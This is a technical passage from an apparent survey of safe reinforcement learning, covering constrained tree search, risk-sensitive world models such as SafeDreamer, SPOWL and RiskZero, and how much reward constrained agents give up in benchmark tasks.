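LAMBDA also guards against the worst-case model, but it handles the constraint with a modified Lagrangian and still violated it. Pessimism about the model was therefore not enough to prevent violations. As and colleagues believe that CERL's log-barrier optimiser was crucial, although CERL also estimates uncertainty better. They consider a theoretical guarantee of safety practically impossible for tasks of this kind, because it would require a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and accurate gradients.

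More recently, researchers have tried to make pessimism less restrictive and to prove that it works. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods often tighten constraints too much. Their agent draws complete models from a probability distribution and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in each one. Because each model stays fixed for a whole episode, the agent does not combine the worst steps of different models, unlike the planner of Liu and colleagues.

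For the guarantee, at least one sampled model has to be close to the real dynamics. If each sample has a probability q of being close, the number of samples M needed for a 95% chance of this is

$$M \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-q)}.$$

When q = 0.01, the agent needs 299 samples. But q shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If q is 0.1 for one variable, it is 0.0001 for four, and the agent needs about 30,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. They tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot. For high-dimensional tasks, they use an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof for Gaussian-process models does not cover.

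Requiring safety in every sampled model would still exclude the middle route in the five-model example until the agent had better data. Vignola and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, which requires the agent to collect enough information in each episode. This constraint affects the agent's behaviour only when the most rewarding safe policy would provide too little information. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) has a similar goal. Its agent explores using plans that are safe under all plausible dynamics until it can certify every truly safe policy, up to a chosen tolerance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) increases the predicted cost, much as Ma and colleagues do, and proves that the total loss of reward grows more slowly than the length of training.

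Guarantees of safety from the first episode all require prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume that the designer can bound how far the initial model is from reality, and that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin under every model within that bound. In the three-route task, taking the long route would be such a policy. If that route were closed, the agent would have no safe way to collect its first data.

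## Planning ahead with a learned model

Most of the methods so far choose a policy and then run it. An agent that plans at decision time, like Liu and colleagues' robot, makes a new plan before each action. It only has to exclude dangerous futures that start from its current state, a smaller task than excluding every dangerous policy. But it must repeat this task at every step and divide a limit on the whole episode among many decisions.

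An agent with a few discrete actions can search a tree of possible futures. When actions are continuous, such as motor forces, planners usually sample whole sequences of actions and simulate them in a latent world model, a learned model that predicts a compressed version of the state. Both kinds of search stop after a limited number of steps, so the agent also needs an estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step.

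### A linear program over a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree by repeated simulation. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows actions that have a high estimated value or few visits. When it leaves the tree, it adds the new states and updates the estimates along its path. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, combines this search with a neural network that estimates the value of each new state, so simulations do not have to run to the end of the game.

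Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, added a limit Δ on the probability of ever entering a failure state. Their algorithm, RAlph, uses a predictor that estimates the later risk of failure as well as the later return. After the simulations, RAlph chooses its action by solving

$$\max_x \sum_{h} x_h\left(R_h + \gamma^{n_h} v_h\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h} x_h\, r_h \le \Delta.$$

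The sums run over the leaves of the tree. For each leaf h, x_h is the probability of reaching it, R_h is the reward collected on the way, and n_h is the number of steps. The predictor supplies v_h and r_h, the return and risk from the leaf onward. Flow constraints link the probabilities, as they do for occupancy measures. This is the linear program of a CMDP, but its size depends on the number of simulations instead of the number of states.

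An example adapted from Brázdil and colleagues shows how it works. The limit Δ is 0.6, and the agent can gamble or stop. A gamble earns 1 point, destroys the agent half the time and otherwise puts it back where it was. The predictor gives a later risk of 0.4 to an agent that survives the gamble and 0.1 to one that stops. If the agent gambles with probability p, its total risk is

$$p\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4) + (1-p) \times 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.6p,$$

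so it may gamble five times out of six. The predicted 0.1 is actually an error, because an agent that has stopped cannot fail. With the correct value of 0, the agent could gamble six times out of seven.

After each step, RAlph computes a new limit for the rest of the episode. Lost gambles account for a risk of 5/6 × 0.5 = 0.417, and stopping for 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.017, which leaves 0.167 of the original 0.6. The probability that the agent would gamble and survive was 0.417, so its new limit is 0.167/0.417 = 0.4. If it had been certain to gamble, the new limit would be 0.2.

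This update can let the agent exceed its risk limit because, for every outcome that did not occur, RAlph uses the lowest risk the agent could have achieved there, which Brázdil and colleagues call an optimistic estimate. Suppose a step leads to one of two states with equal probability, the limit is 0.1, and each state offers a safe action and a more rewarding one with a risk of 0.2. In the first state, RAlph counts the second as having no risk, so it sets the new limit to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and allows the risky action. The same happens in the second state, so the agent always takes the risky action and its total risk is 0.2, twice the limit. Using the risk that the linear program had planned for the other state would prevent this.

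RAlph has no formal guarantee, because the predictor may be wrong. If no policy in the tree meets the limit, the algorithm raises the limit to the lowest risk in the tree. During training, it also treats this as a sign that its predictions are too pessimistic, so it explores without regard to the limit.

In the experiments, either a robot collects gold in a grid with traps or a gambler with a small fortune tries to reach a target without losing everything. The comparison method, RAMCP, also searches a tree but has no learned predictor. The table gives the average return over up to 1,000 test episodes, with the share of failures in brackets. A limit of 1 is equivalent to having no limit.

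| Task | Number of states | Limit | RAlph | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 0 | 40.0 (0) | 12.8 (0) |
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 46.8 (0.094) | 30.8 (0.082) |
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 52.4 (0.196) | 45.1 (0.193) |
| Hallway 2 | 44 | 0 | 61.0 (0) | Timed out |
| Hallway 2 | 44 | 0.1 | 65.8 (0.075) | Timed out |
| Hallway 2 | 44 | 1 | 70.1 (0.136) | 60.2 (0.150) |
| Hallway 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 281.7 (0.001) | 93.2 (0.649) |
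| Hallway 4 | 6,553,600 | 0 | 1,270 (0) | Timed out |
| Hallway 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | 1,311 (0.062) | Timed out |
| Hallway 4 | 6,553,600 | 1 | 1,276 (0.110) | Timed out |
| Gambler | 50 | 0.05 | 23.3 (0.035) | 17.8 (0.234) |

RAlph stayed within its limit in every setting, but 1,000 episodes without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. In the largest hallway, RAlph earned less without a limit than with a limit of 0.1. The best policy without a limit cannot be worse than the best policy with one, so the search must have missed it. Brázdil and colleagues note that the limit keeps the search in a smaller part of the state space, which helps when the risky paths also earn little reward.

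A limit of 0 produced some odd behaviour. In one hallway, the robot could not walk towards the gold without risking a slip into the trap, so it circled four squares until a random slip carried it past. This was perfectly safe but very slow, as with the taxi that steers into a wall.

RAlph learns only its predictor, which was a lookup table in these experiments. The search uses the true transition probabilities, so the experiments do not include the model errors described in the previous section.

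### A limit on the worst outcomes

A limit on the probability of failure treats all failures alike. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, instead limit the CVaR of the total cost, the average over its worst cases. At each node of the tree, their search follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + b_R(s,a) - \lambda_s\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a) + b_C(s,a) - B_s\right).$$

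Q is the estimated return and B_s is the remaining cost budget. The bonuses b_R and b_C are larger for actions with few visits. The bonus b_R encourages the search to try them, while b_C makes them look more dangerous. The multiplier λ_s rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds B_s.

The budget B_s is the same for every action at a node, so it cancels out when the search compares actions and affects the choice only through λ_s. The search therefore ranks actions with an adjustable penalty and never removes one from the tree, whereas RAlph's linear program rules out every mixture of actions whose estimated risk is above the limit.

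The main theorem covers errors due to limited sampling. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that the search has visited every internal node at least N times. For the worst fraction α of cases and a single constraint, the requirement is

$$N \ge \frac{4}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the worst 10% of cases, with 95% confidence and an error of 0.1, this is about 148,000 visits to each internal node. The proof uses average costs per step, which range from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is not especially small.

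The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find a policy that meets the limit. It assumes that the simulations follow the true dynamics, and its proof treats them as independent draws, although a tree search changes which actions it tries most often as it runs. The proof also sets the number of samples equal to the planning horizon at one point. With the 20-step horizon of the driving experiments, this gives an error margin of about 4.3 at 95% confidence, even though the average cost per step can never exceed 1.

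A second version, W-MCTS, allows for errors in a learned model by adding a surcharge to the estimated CVaR. The surcharge is proportional to ε₀/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and ε₀ is the assumed size of the initial model error. If the estimate with its surcharge is within the limit, the true CVaR is too, with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{T^2} - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2},$$

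where T is the number of simulations. More simulations cannot remove the last term. For 95% confidence, ε₀ has to be about 1.36, and for the worst 10% of cases the surcharge then falls below 0.1 only after about 18,400 visits. Zhang and colleagues did not use a known ε₀ in their experiments.

They first tested both versions in a grid with hazardous squares. Both brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, but ordinary tree search did not. They then ran four simulated driving tasks 30 times each. The table gives the results for the highway task, averaged over the 30 runs. TRPO is a model-free algorithm, used here with a Lagrange multiplier.

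| Method | Reward | Cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Reward + cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.984 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.984 |
| Risk-averse tree search | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.979 |
| Earlier constrained tree search | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.987 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.342 | 0.651 | 0.739 | 0.993 |

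The new methods have both the highest reward and the lowest cost. But for all seven methods on all four tasks, reward and cost add up to between 0.979 and 1.002. In these tasks, reward is practically 1 minus cost, so the agent never has to choose between them. The experiments can show which method drives best, but not how well it trades reward for safety.

It is also unclear whether the agents met their limit of 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step horizon. If the table's CVaR values are averages per step, every method exceeded the limit on the highway, including W-MCTS, but if they are totals, every method met it, including ordinary tree search.

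### Risk measures in a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans by searching a tree without being given the rules of the game. Its model predicts only what the search uses, such as rewards, values and promising actions, and does not reproduce everything the agent observes.

Such a model can be perfect for maximising the mean return and useless for avoiding risk. A model that always predicts a return of 9 for the short route is right about the mean. But it gives a CVaR of 9 for the worst tenth of cases, when the true value is 0, so the agent would take the short route however risk-averse it was. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) prove that a standard way of learning models that are good enough for optimal risk-neutral planning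 is not good enough for risk-sensitive planning. They propose two stricter requirements based on the whole distribution of returns. The first works for any risk measure but is intractable, and the second is a practical variation.

RiskZero follows the same reasoning. Yassin and Wen, in *RiskZero*, present it as the first method of the MuZero family for risk-sensitive decisions. Its networks predict distributions in place of means, and the search combines them in three steps:

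1. It draws samples of the return collected so far, of the rewards along a branch of the tree and of the return after the end of the branch.
2. It adds them up to get samples of the return for the whole episode.
3. It sorts these samples and averages them with weights that depend on the risk measure. For CVaR, only the worst fraction gets any weight.

The sum must include the return collected so far because a risk measure of the total depends on what has already happened, as with the robot that had incurred a cost of 24.

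The convergence theorem guarantees that the estimated risk values approach those of the best stationary policy as training continues indefinitely. It requires a softmax policy, which gives every action a positive probability, and every possible history must also remain possible throughout training. Four actions over 20 steps produce about 1.1 trillion action sequences, so in practice an agent will never see most of them. The theorem does not limit the number of dangerous episodes during training.

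Yassin and Wen tested RiskZero with camera images as input in environments built to require risk-sensitive choices, and on larger combinatorial tasks. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods and learned from less data. The search also recovered the correct distributions of returns.

RiskZero is restricted to deterministic dynamics, discrete actions and stationary policies. The restriction to deterministic dynamics matters most for safety, because a model that predicts a single next state for each action can represent an uncertain return but not two different situations that the agent might face. Suppose a bump on the short route damages the robot's brakes on one trip in ten. A model with several possible next states would let the agent plan to slow down on those trips, which a deterministic model cannot distinguish from the others. Yassin and Wen suggest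 combining a stochastic version of MuZero with a running total in the state, which would also address the restriction to stationary policies.

RiskZero also has no cost limit, so an accident counts only if it lowers the return.

### Dangers beyond the end of the plan

Suppose a robot plans five steps ahead and can enter a narrow corridor that earns more reward than the open floor. The corridor leads to a hazard eight steps away, and the robot cannot turn round inside it. At the entrance, no five-step plan reaches the hazard, so the robot goes in. Three steps later, the hazard first appears in its plans, and all of them lead to it. Replanning at every step does not help, because the robot could only have avoided the hazard by staying out of the corridor.

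A longer simulation would reveal the hazard, but it takes more time and lets prediction errors build up. *SafeDreamer* makes this objection to earlier planners, including Liu and colleagues' planner, which simulated only eight steps and did not estimate what came afterwards.

The usual remedy is a learned cost value function, also known as a cost critic. It estimates the total future cost from a state, and the planner adds this estimate at the end of each plan:

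$$\hat J_C = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\,\hat c_{t+i} + \gamma^H\,\hat V_C(s_{t+H}).$$

In the corridor, the five predicted costs are still 0. But if V̂_C is accurate and there is no discounting, its value at the end of the plan is 1, so the plan's total cost is 1 and the robot stays out. The risk r_h at the leaves of RAlph's tree has the same purpose.

The algorithm trains the cost value function by moving the estimate for each state towards the cost of the next step plus the estimate for the state that follows. After the robot hits the hazard, the estimate rises for the square just before it, then for the square before that, and eventually for the entrance. A five-step planner can therefore avoid a danger eight or eighty steps away. But if the robot has never met the hazard or anything like it, V̂_C may be close to 0 in the corridor, and the robot enters as before.

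The estimate also depends on the policy it describes. If the corridor had an exit just before the hazard and the current policy always missed it, V̂_C would be 1 even though a careful agent could pass through safely, and the planner would reject a safe plan. The opposite error, accepting an unsafe plan, is worse. It can occur when V̂_C is low for a cautious policy that the planner does not go on to follow.

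### A cost predictor in a world model

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the next action. A latent world model compresses each image into a much smaller code and learns to predict the next code from the current one and the chosen action. The agent can then simulate many futures without generating images.

*SafeDreamer* adds safety to Dreamer, an earlier method that learns a world model of this kind. From each code, one network predicts the cost of the current step and another, the cost critic, predicts the cost still to come. To plan, SafeDreamer draws sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained for reward, and simulates them in the world model. It then has to decide which plans are safe. It takes the predicted cost of a plan, divides by the number of steps H in the plan and multiplies by the length L of an episode:

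$$\hat J'_C = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\,\hat c_{t+i} < d.$$

SafeDreamer then selects and refines plans much as Liu and colleagues' planner does. If enough plans pass, it favours those with high return; otherwise, it favours plans with low predicted cost.

This test is much stricter than it appears from the budget. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted cost is below about 0.375, so a plan with one step that is certain to be unsafe fails. As long as the agent has enough safer plans, it cannot use part of its budget on a shortcut, even if it has not yet incurred any cost. The test also ignores past costs, so it does not become stricter for an agent that has already used up its budget.

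More importantly, SafeDreamer leaves the cost critic out of the test to avoid the critic's errors. The test therefore cannot detect dangers beyond the end of the plan, so every plan in the corridor would pass.

One of the three versions of the algorithm partly corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier. It ranks the plans that pass by

$$\hat J_R - \lambda\,\hat J_C,$$

where Ĵ_C includes the critic's estimate. A PID update, the one Stooke and colleagues proposed, adjusts λ to the cost that the agent incurs in real episodes. The corridor is now less attractive, but the critic can only lower a plan's rank. If λ is small or the reward in the corridor is high enough, the robot still goes in. It would probably have to hit the hazard several times before λ rose enough to keep it out.

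The version without the multiplier has only the safety test. The third version does not plan at decision time, since planning takes too long for some uses. It trains a policy in the background on simulated runs of 15 steps, with the critic's estimate at the end of each run, and afterwards the agent needs only the policy. The multiplier then acts on the policy's expected cost, and no test removes individual plans.

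### Switching between a planner and a safe policy

Planners can exploit errors in a learned model. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis on continuous control, also notes this problem. A policy is less exposed to it because it does not search at decision time.

SPOWL, the method in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), combines planning with a learned policy and lets the agent choose between them at every step. Its world model encodes observations without reconstructing them. The encoding only has to support predictions of the next encoding, of reward and cost, and of their future totals. The model can therefore leave out irrelevant details, but it may also leave out details of a danger that has not yet caused any cost.

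SPOWL has no fixed cost threshold for plans. Latyshev and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold has to be large enough to allow exploration but small enough to make the final policy safe, and that no single value suits the whole of training. SPOWL instead takes its thresholds from the policy:

1. It simulates a set of plans that follow the safe policy and computes their average return and average cost. These two averages are the thresholds.
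2. It draws further plans at random and keeps those whose return is at least the first threshold and whose cost is at most the second. If none qualifies, it falls back on the policy's own plans.
3. It refines the plans with the highest return over several rounds, which gives one proposed action.
4. It compares this action with the policy's action. It carries out the proposed action only if the value functions predict at least as much return and no more cost. Otherwise it follows the policy.

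Suppose the policy's plans have an average return of 8 and an average cost of 0.3.

| Plan | Return | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | Rejected, too dangerous |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | Kept |
| C | 7 | 0 | Rejected, return too low |

As the rejection of plan C shows, the planner never gives up return to be safer than the policy. It can find improvements that don't require this trade-off, but only training the policy can make the agent accept less reward for less danger. The threshold is also only as strict as the policy is safe. Early in training, when the policy's plans might have an average cost of 30, a plan with a cost of 29 qualifies.

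The comparison in step 4 has a sound basis if the estimates are exact. The cost value of an action is the expected cost of taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. If the agent departs from the policy only when doing so does not raise this value, its total expected cost cannot exceed the policy's, however often it departs. Maeda and colleagues had to divide their limit by the number of possible departures because each one could add danger. SPOWL does not need this division because it allows no increase in expected cost.

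The comparison is less reliable with learned estimates. It avoids one source of error because it starts from the current state and simulates no further steps. But the search chose the proposed action from many candidates partly by using the same value functions, so they are more likely to underestimate the cost of that action than the cost of the policy's action.

SPOWL uses ensembles to guard against some of these errors. For each step within a plan, it takes the ensemble's highest predicted cost. For the return beyond the plan, it averages the ensemble when comparing plans and takes the lower of two estimates in training to reduce bias. For the cost beyond the plan, it uses the average in both cases. Its cost estimates are therefore pessimistic within the plan but not beyond it, even though the planner has no other information about later dangers.

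The policy itself comes from an augmented Lagrangian, which SafeDreamer's background version also uses. If the predicted future cost exceeds its limit by an amount x, the training loss increases by

$$\lambda x + \frac{\mu}{2}x^2,$$

and the multiplier λ then rises by μx. The extra weight μ never decreases, so the same excess is punished more and more heavily as training goes on. When the cost is far enough below the limit, the penalty becomes constant and no longer affects the policy.

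### What near-zero cost means

*SafeDreamer* claims "nearly zero-cost performance" on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with camera images as well as simpler observations. Latyshev and colleagues likewise claim near-zero violations for SPOWL, and report that it outperforms both fixed thresholds and existing methods. Such results would greatly improve on Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. *SafeDreamer* motivates its design by observing that Lagrangian methods often fail when the limit approaches zero, either exceeding it or meeting it without completing the task.

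SPOWL limits the predicted, discounted future cost to 0.1. If a fraction f of all steps is unsafe and the discount factor is 0.99, this cost is f/(1 − 0.99) = 100f, so f can be at most 0.001. An agent that just meets the limit therefore has about one unsafe step in an episode of 1,000 steps. The limit applies to an average over the agent's stored experience, so a few states can have a high predicted cost if many others have none.

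Like Ray and colleagues, Latyshev and colleagues measure both the cost per test episode and the cost rate over all of training. The difference matters for claims about safety, because an agent with a cost rate of 0.005 over one million training steps has taken 5,000 unsafe steps, even if its cost per test episode is zero.

SafeDreamer and SPOWL both learn what is unsafe from the agent's own experience, so neither can avoid violations during training unless it gets examples of unsafe steps from another source. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model. A near-zero episode cost therefore describes only how the agent behaves after training.

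Even after training, an agent with a mean cost near zero can still have severe episodes. If an agent has a cost of 300 in 0.2% of episodes, much like one of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agents, and no cost in the others, its mean cost is 0.6. In a test of ten episodes, there is a 98% chance that none would be severe and the measured cost would be zero.

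## How much reward the safer agents gave up

*SafeDreamer* and SPOWL both claim near-zero cost, but this is an achievement only if the agent also does its task. How much return an agent gives up for safety depends on which policies are possible in the task and how well the learning algorithm finds the good ones.

### The best return at each budget

The best return attainable with a budget d is

$$V(d) = \max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi).$$

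In the three-route task, the best policy mixes the long and middle routes when the agent's budget is below 0.04, and the middle and short routes when it is from 0.04 to 0.10.

| Budget d | Best policy | V(d) | Loss compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always long | 6.00 | 33% |
| 0.02 | Long half the time, otherwise middle | 6.84 | 24% |
| 0.04 | Always middle | 7.68 | 15% |
| 0.05 | Short one time in six, otherwise middle | 7.90 | 12% |
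| 0.10 | Always short | 9.00 | 0% |

The slope of this curve is λ, the reward lost per unit reduction in failure rate, which rises from 22 to 42 when the budget drops below 0.04. Cutting the failure rate from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the return by 1.10 points, and cutting it from 0.05 to 0 lowers it by another 1.90. An agent that cannot randomise has only three possible returns, so it loses as much reward with a budget of 0.02 as with a budget of 0.

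Tightening the budget never raises the true maximum reward, because every policy that meets a budget of 0.02 also meets one of 0.05.

The height of the curve depends on the layout of the task. If the long route yielded 8.5 points instead of 6, an agent would give up 0.5 points instead of 3 to avoid every failure. A small loss may therefore mean only that the task had a safe route with a high reward.

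### Why measured curves sometimes rise

An experiment measures the policy the algorithm found, which may be far from the best one, so a tighter limit can raise the measured return if it makes learning easier. In the largest hallway of Brázdil and colleagues, for example, the tree search had a slightly higher return with a limit of 0.1 than with no limit.

A limit can help by guiding exploration. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, could not learn air hockey with a KUKA robot arm when it had no information about the constraints. A limit may also make training more stable because the agent has fewer situations to learn about.

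A cautious policy can also earn more reward when failures end episodes early. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step with a fast gait and 0.8 with a slow one, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. If the chance of a fall at each step is 1% with the fast gait and 0.1% with the slow one, the robot earns on average about 100 points per episode with the fast gait and 500 with the slow one. The slow gait is therefore better even without a safety constraint, but an algorithm that learns the fast gait first may never find it.

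*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) includes a task in which the safer agent earned more reward. The benchmark consists of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only camera images. In the task Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and delivers them to a base. Carrying too much incurs a cost and slows the agent down. On the second of three difficulty levels, PPO without any penalty had a return of 4.24 and a cost of 99.6. Subtracting the cost from the reward raised the return to 7.59 and reduced the cost to 6.2. The agent trained without the penalty had failed to find the better policy. The penalty probably helped because the agent receives it as soon as it is overloaded, whereas it receives the reward for a good load only on delivery.

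### The loss in six tasks

On the easiest level, the limits lowered the return in all six tasks. The table compares PPO without a limit to two versions that use a Lagrange multiplier, one with the PID update and one with the standard update. Figures are averages over five training runs, with costs in brackets.

| Task | No limit | PID update | Loss | Standard update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
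| Armament Burden | 9.68 (109.3) | 8.99 (49.8) | 7% | 7.51 (52.4) | 22% |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 (172.9) | 45.23 (50.5) | 12% | 42.40 (52.0) | 18% |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 (52.4) | 38.19 (4.9) | 25% | 36.37 (5.3) | 28% |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 (41.1) | 43.27 (5.0) | 45% | 29.09 (5.6) | 63% |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 (475.6) | 231.53 (43.9) | 5% | 147.24 (45.0) | 40% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 (14.3) | 26.51 (5.3) | 11% | 21.49 (5.6) | 28% |

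In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to climb down a cave without hurting itself in a fall. The two constrained agents had almost the same cost, but one lost 5% of the return and the other lost 40%. A third agent, trained with a fixed penalty, had a return of 237.72 at a cost of only 0.69. Safety in this task therefore requires giving up at most about 2% of the return, and nearly all of the 40% loss comes from the learning algorithm.

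Reward and safety do seem to conflict in Collateral Damage, where the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies while neutral creatures wander nearby. The agent killed about 79 enemies and 41 neutral creatures per episode without a limit, compared with 43 enemies and 5 neutral creatures with the PID update. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that the agent can always avoid costs, but here that presumably means waiting for a clear shot.

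A better training schedule can recover some of the lost reward without loosening the cost limit. In the hardest version of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and has to avoid harmful ones, the PID agent had a return of 6.65 after 300 million steps. When it spent 100 million steps on each difficulty level in turn, its return was 18.82, with a cost still below 5. That is nearly three times as high, but still 65% below the 53.16 of an agent trained without a limit for 500 million steps.

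Tomilin and colleagues also trained the standard-update version under looser and tighter budgets. Tighter budgets lowered the return, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the budget. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for agents that have to estimate the limit. Pessimistic estimates lead to fewer violations and a larger loss of reward, while optimistic estimates do the opposite.

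### Learning where the danger is

Cautious agents lose some return without gaining any safety from it. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue that a few heavy penalties early in training can make an agent overestimate the danger everywhere, so it stops exploring. In a small gridworld with an island surrounded by water, their deep Q-network stayed safe by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start and did not reach the goal consistently. The same algorithm learned to reach the goal after they added the distance to the nearest water to its input.

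In larger tasks, the agent has to learn how many steps away the next unsafe state is. A separate network uses the agent's recent experience to predict this, and outputs a probability for each range of distances. The policy receives these probabilities along with the state. The reward, the cost and the limit stay the same.

Mani and colleagues varied the strictness of the safety settings in two tasks. In AdroitHandPen, a robot hand turns a pen to a target orientation without dropping it, and in Ant, a four-legged robot runs without falling. They made CPO stricter by lowering its cost limit and a Lagrangian method stricter by raising the starting value of its multiplier. Stricter settings reduced both the failures during training and the final return for every agent. Adding the safety representation gave agents a higher return for the same number of failures.

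The paper shows this sweep only as a graph, but gives numbers for AdroitHandPen at a single limit, averaged over five runs. CRPO alternates between raising the return and lowering the cost, and Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state.

| Algorithm | Return, original | Return, with representation | Training failures, original | Training failures, with representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
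| TRPO with PID multiplier | 4,809 | 5,963 | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 8,800 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Sauté | 3,831 | 4,094 | 9,100 | 6,316 |

With the representation, CPO's return rose by 73% and its failures fell by 28%. The gain in return is large even compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 1,798 without the representation and 1,392 with it. Sauté's gain of 263 points is too small to be meaningful, given its standard deviation of 1,783 without the representation.

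V(d) depends only on the task, so the representation cannot change it and can only bring the learned policies closer to that curve. The graph also counts failures during training, whereas V(d) describes the finished policy, so the graph does not show how much return two finished policies with the same failure rate would earn.

The strictest limit for CPO, 0.01, allows the hand to drop the pen in 1% of episodes. With this limit, the agent learned nothing about the task and did not move. Mani and colleagues therefore set the limit to 0.1 in their main comparison.

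### Higher returns from breaking the limit

Returns can be compared fairly only between policies that meet the cost limit. Hazra and colleagues tested their method, IP3O, on robots that should run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25. On the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, PCPO, a relative of CPO, and the first-order method of Zhang and colleagues earned more than IP3O but had trouble finding policies that met the cost limit. In the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, PCPO and the penalty method IPO also earned more than IP3O but failed to meet the limit.

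IP3O's returns in the navigation tasks need the same caution, because it frequently broke the limit there too. The method gives the agent an incentive to lower its cost even when it is below the limit, and a parameter sets how far below the limit this incentive reaches. At one unit of cost below the limit, the incentive has about 14% of its full strength when the parameter is 0.5, as it was for the running robots, but practically none when it is 0.1, as it was for navigation. When Hazra and colleagues lowered the parameter to 0.1 for two of the running robots, the return rose and violations became frequent. They present these results as graphs, so the exact gain is unclear.

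The methods used for comparison often violate the safety constraints. With a cost limit of 20, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that every baseline broke the limit in at least one task. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that soft actor-critic outperformed the paper's constrained method in two tasks, quadrotor flight and a simpler form of air hockey, but the final policy still violated the constraints. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports each method's reward alongside its probability of staying safe, and the methods that earned more reward than SB-TRPO were usually much less safe.

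Combining return and cost into a single score can hide whether an agent meets its cost limit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) divides the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to an agent without a limit. In the three-route task, the middle route scores 60/14.7 = 4.1 and the long route scores 100/33.3 = 3.0. The middle route therefore ranks above the long route even if the budget is 0.02, which the middle route exceeds.

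### Other checks on a comparison

An agent can also meet the limit without doing the task. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a simulated racing car on a track with obstacles, under a cost limit of 25. Three standard methods had average costs between 20.9 and 23.0, but their returns were only 0.1 to 0.2 because the car hardly moved forward. The paper's own method, which uses an image-recognition model to spot danger before a collision, had a return of 31.8 at a cost of 22.5.

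This apparent success did not carry over to new tracks, where the method's average return was 0.07, about the same as for the car that hardly moved. The method also adds an image-based bonus to the reward during training. If the 31.8 includes this bonus, it overstates how well the car drove.

The budget that the experimenter sets may differ greatly from the cost that the agent incurs. The same paper trained a simpler version of its method with three budgets, once each:

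| Budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |

The agent ignored all three budgets, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward it would have given up to meet them. Plotting these returns against the budget would wrongly suggest that safety requires no loss of reward. A measured curve should therefore plot return against the cost the agent actually incurred.

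When results are averaged over only a few training runs, one unsafe policy can noticeably raise the average return while the average cost stays within the limit. The average return of 31.8 comes from five runs, with returns from 15.8 to 52.5 and costs from 16.1 to 32.6. Only the run with the highest return broke the cost limit, and without it the average return is 26.7.

Costs during training need to be reported separately from those of the final policy. In the Point robot's goal task, Mani and colleagues set a cost limit of 10 per 1,000-step episode. Over all of training, CPO averaged 16.1 unsafe steps per 1,000 without the safety representation and 14.9 with it. Both agents were therefore well over the limit on average while they learned, even if their final policies met it.

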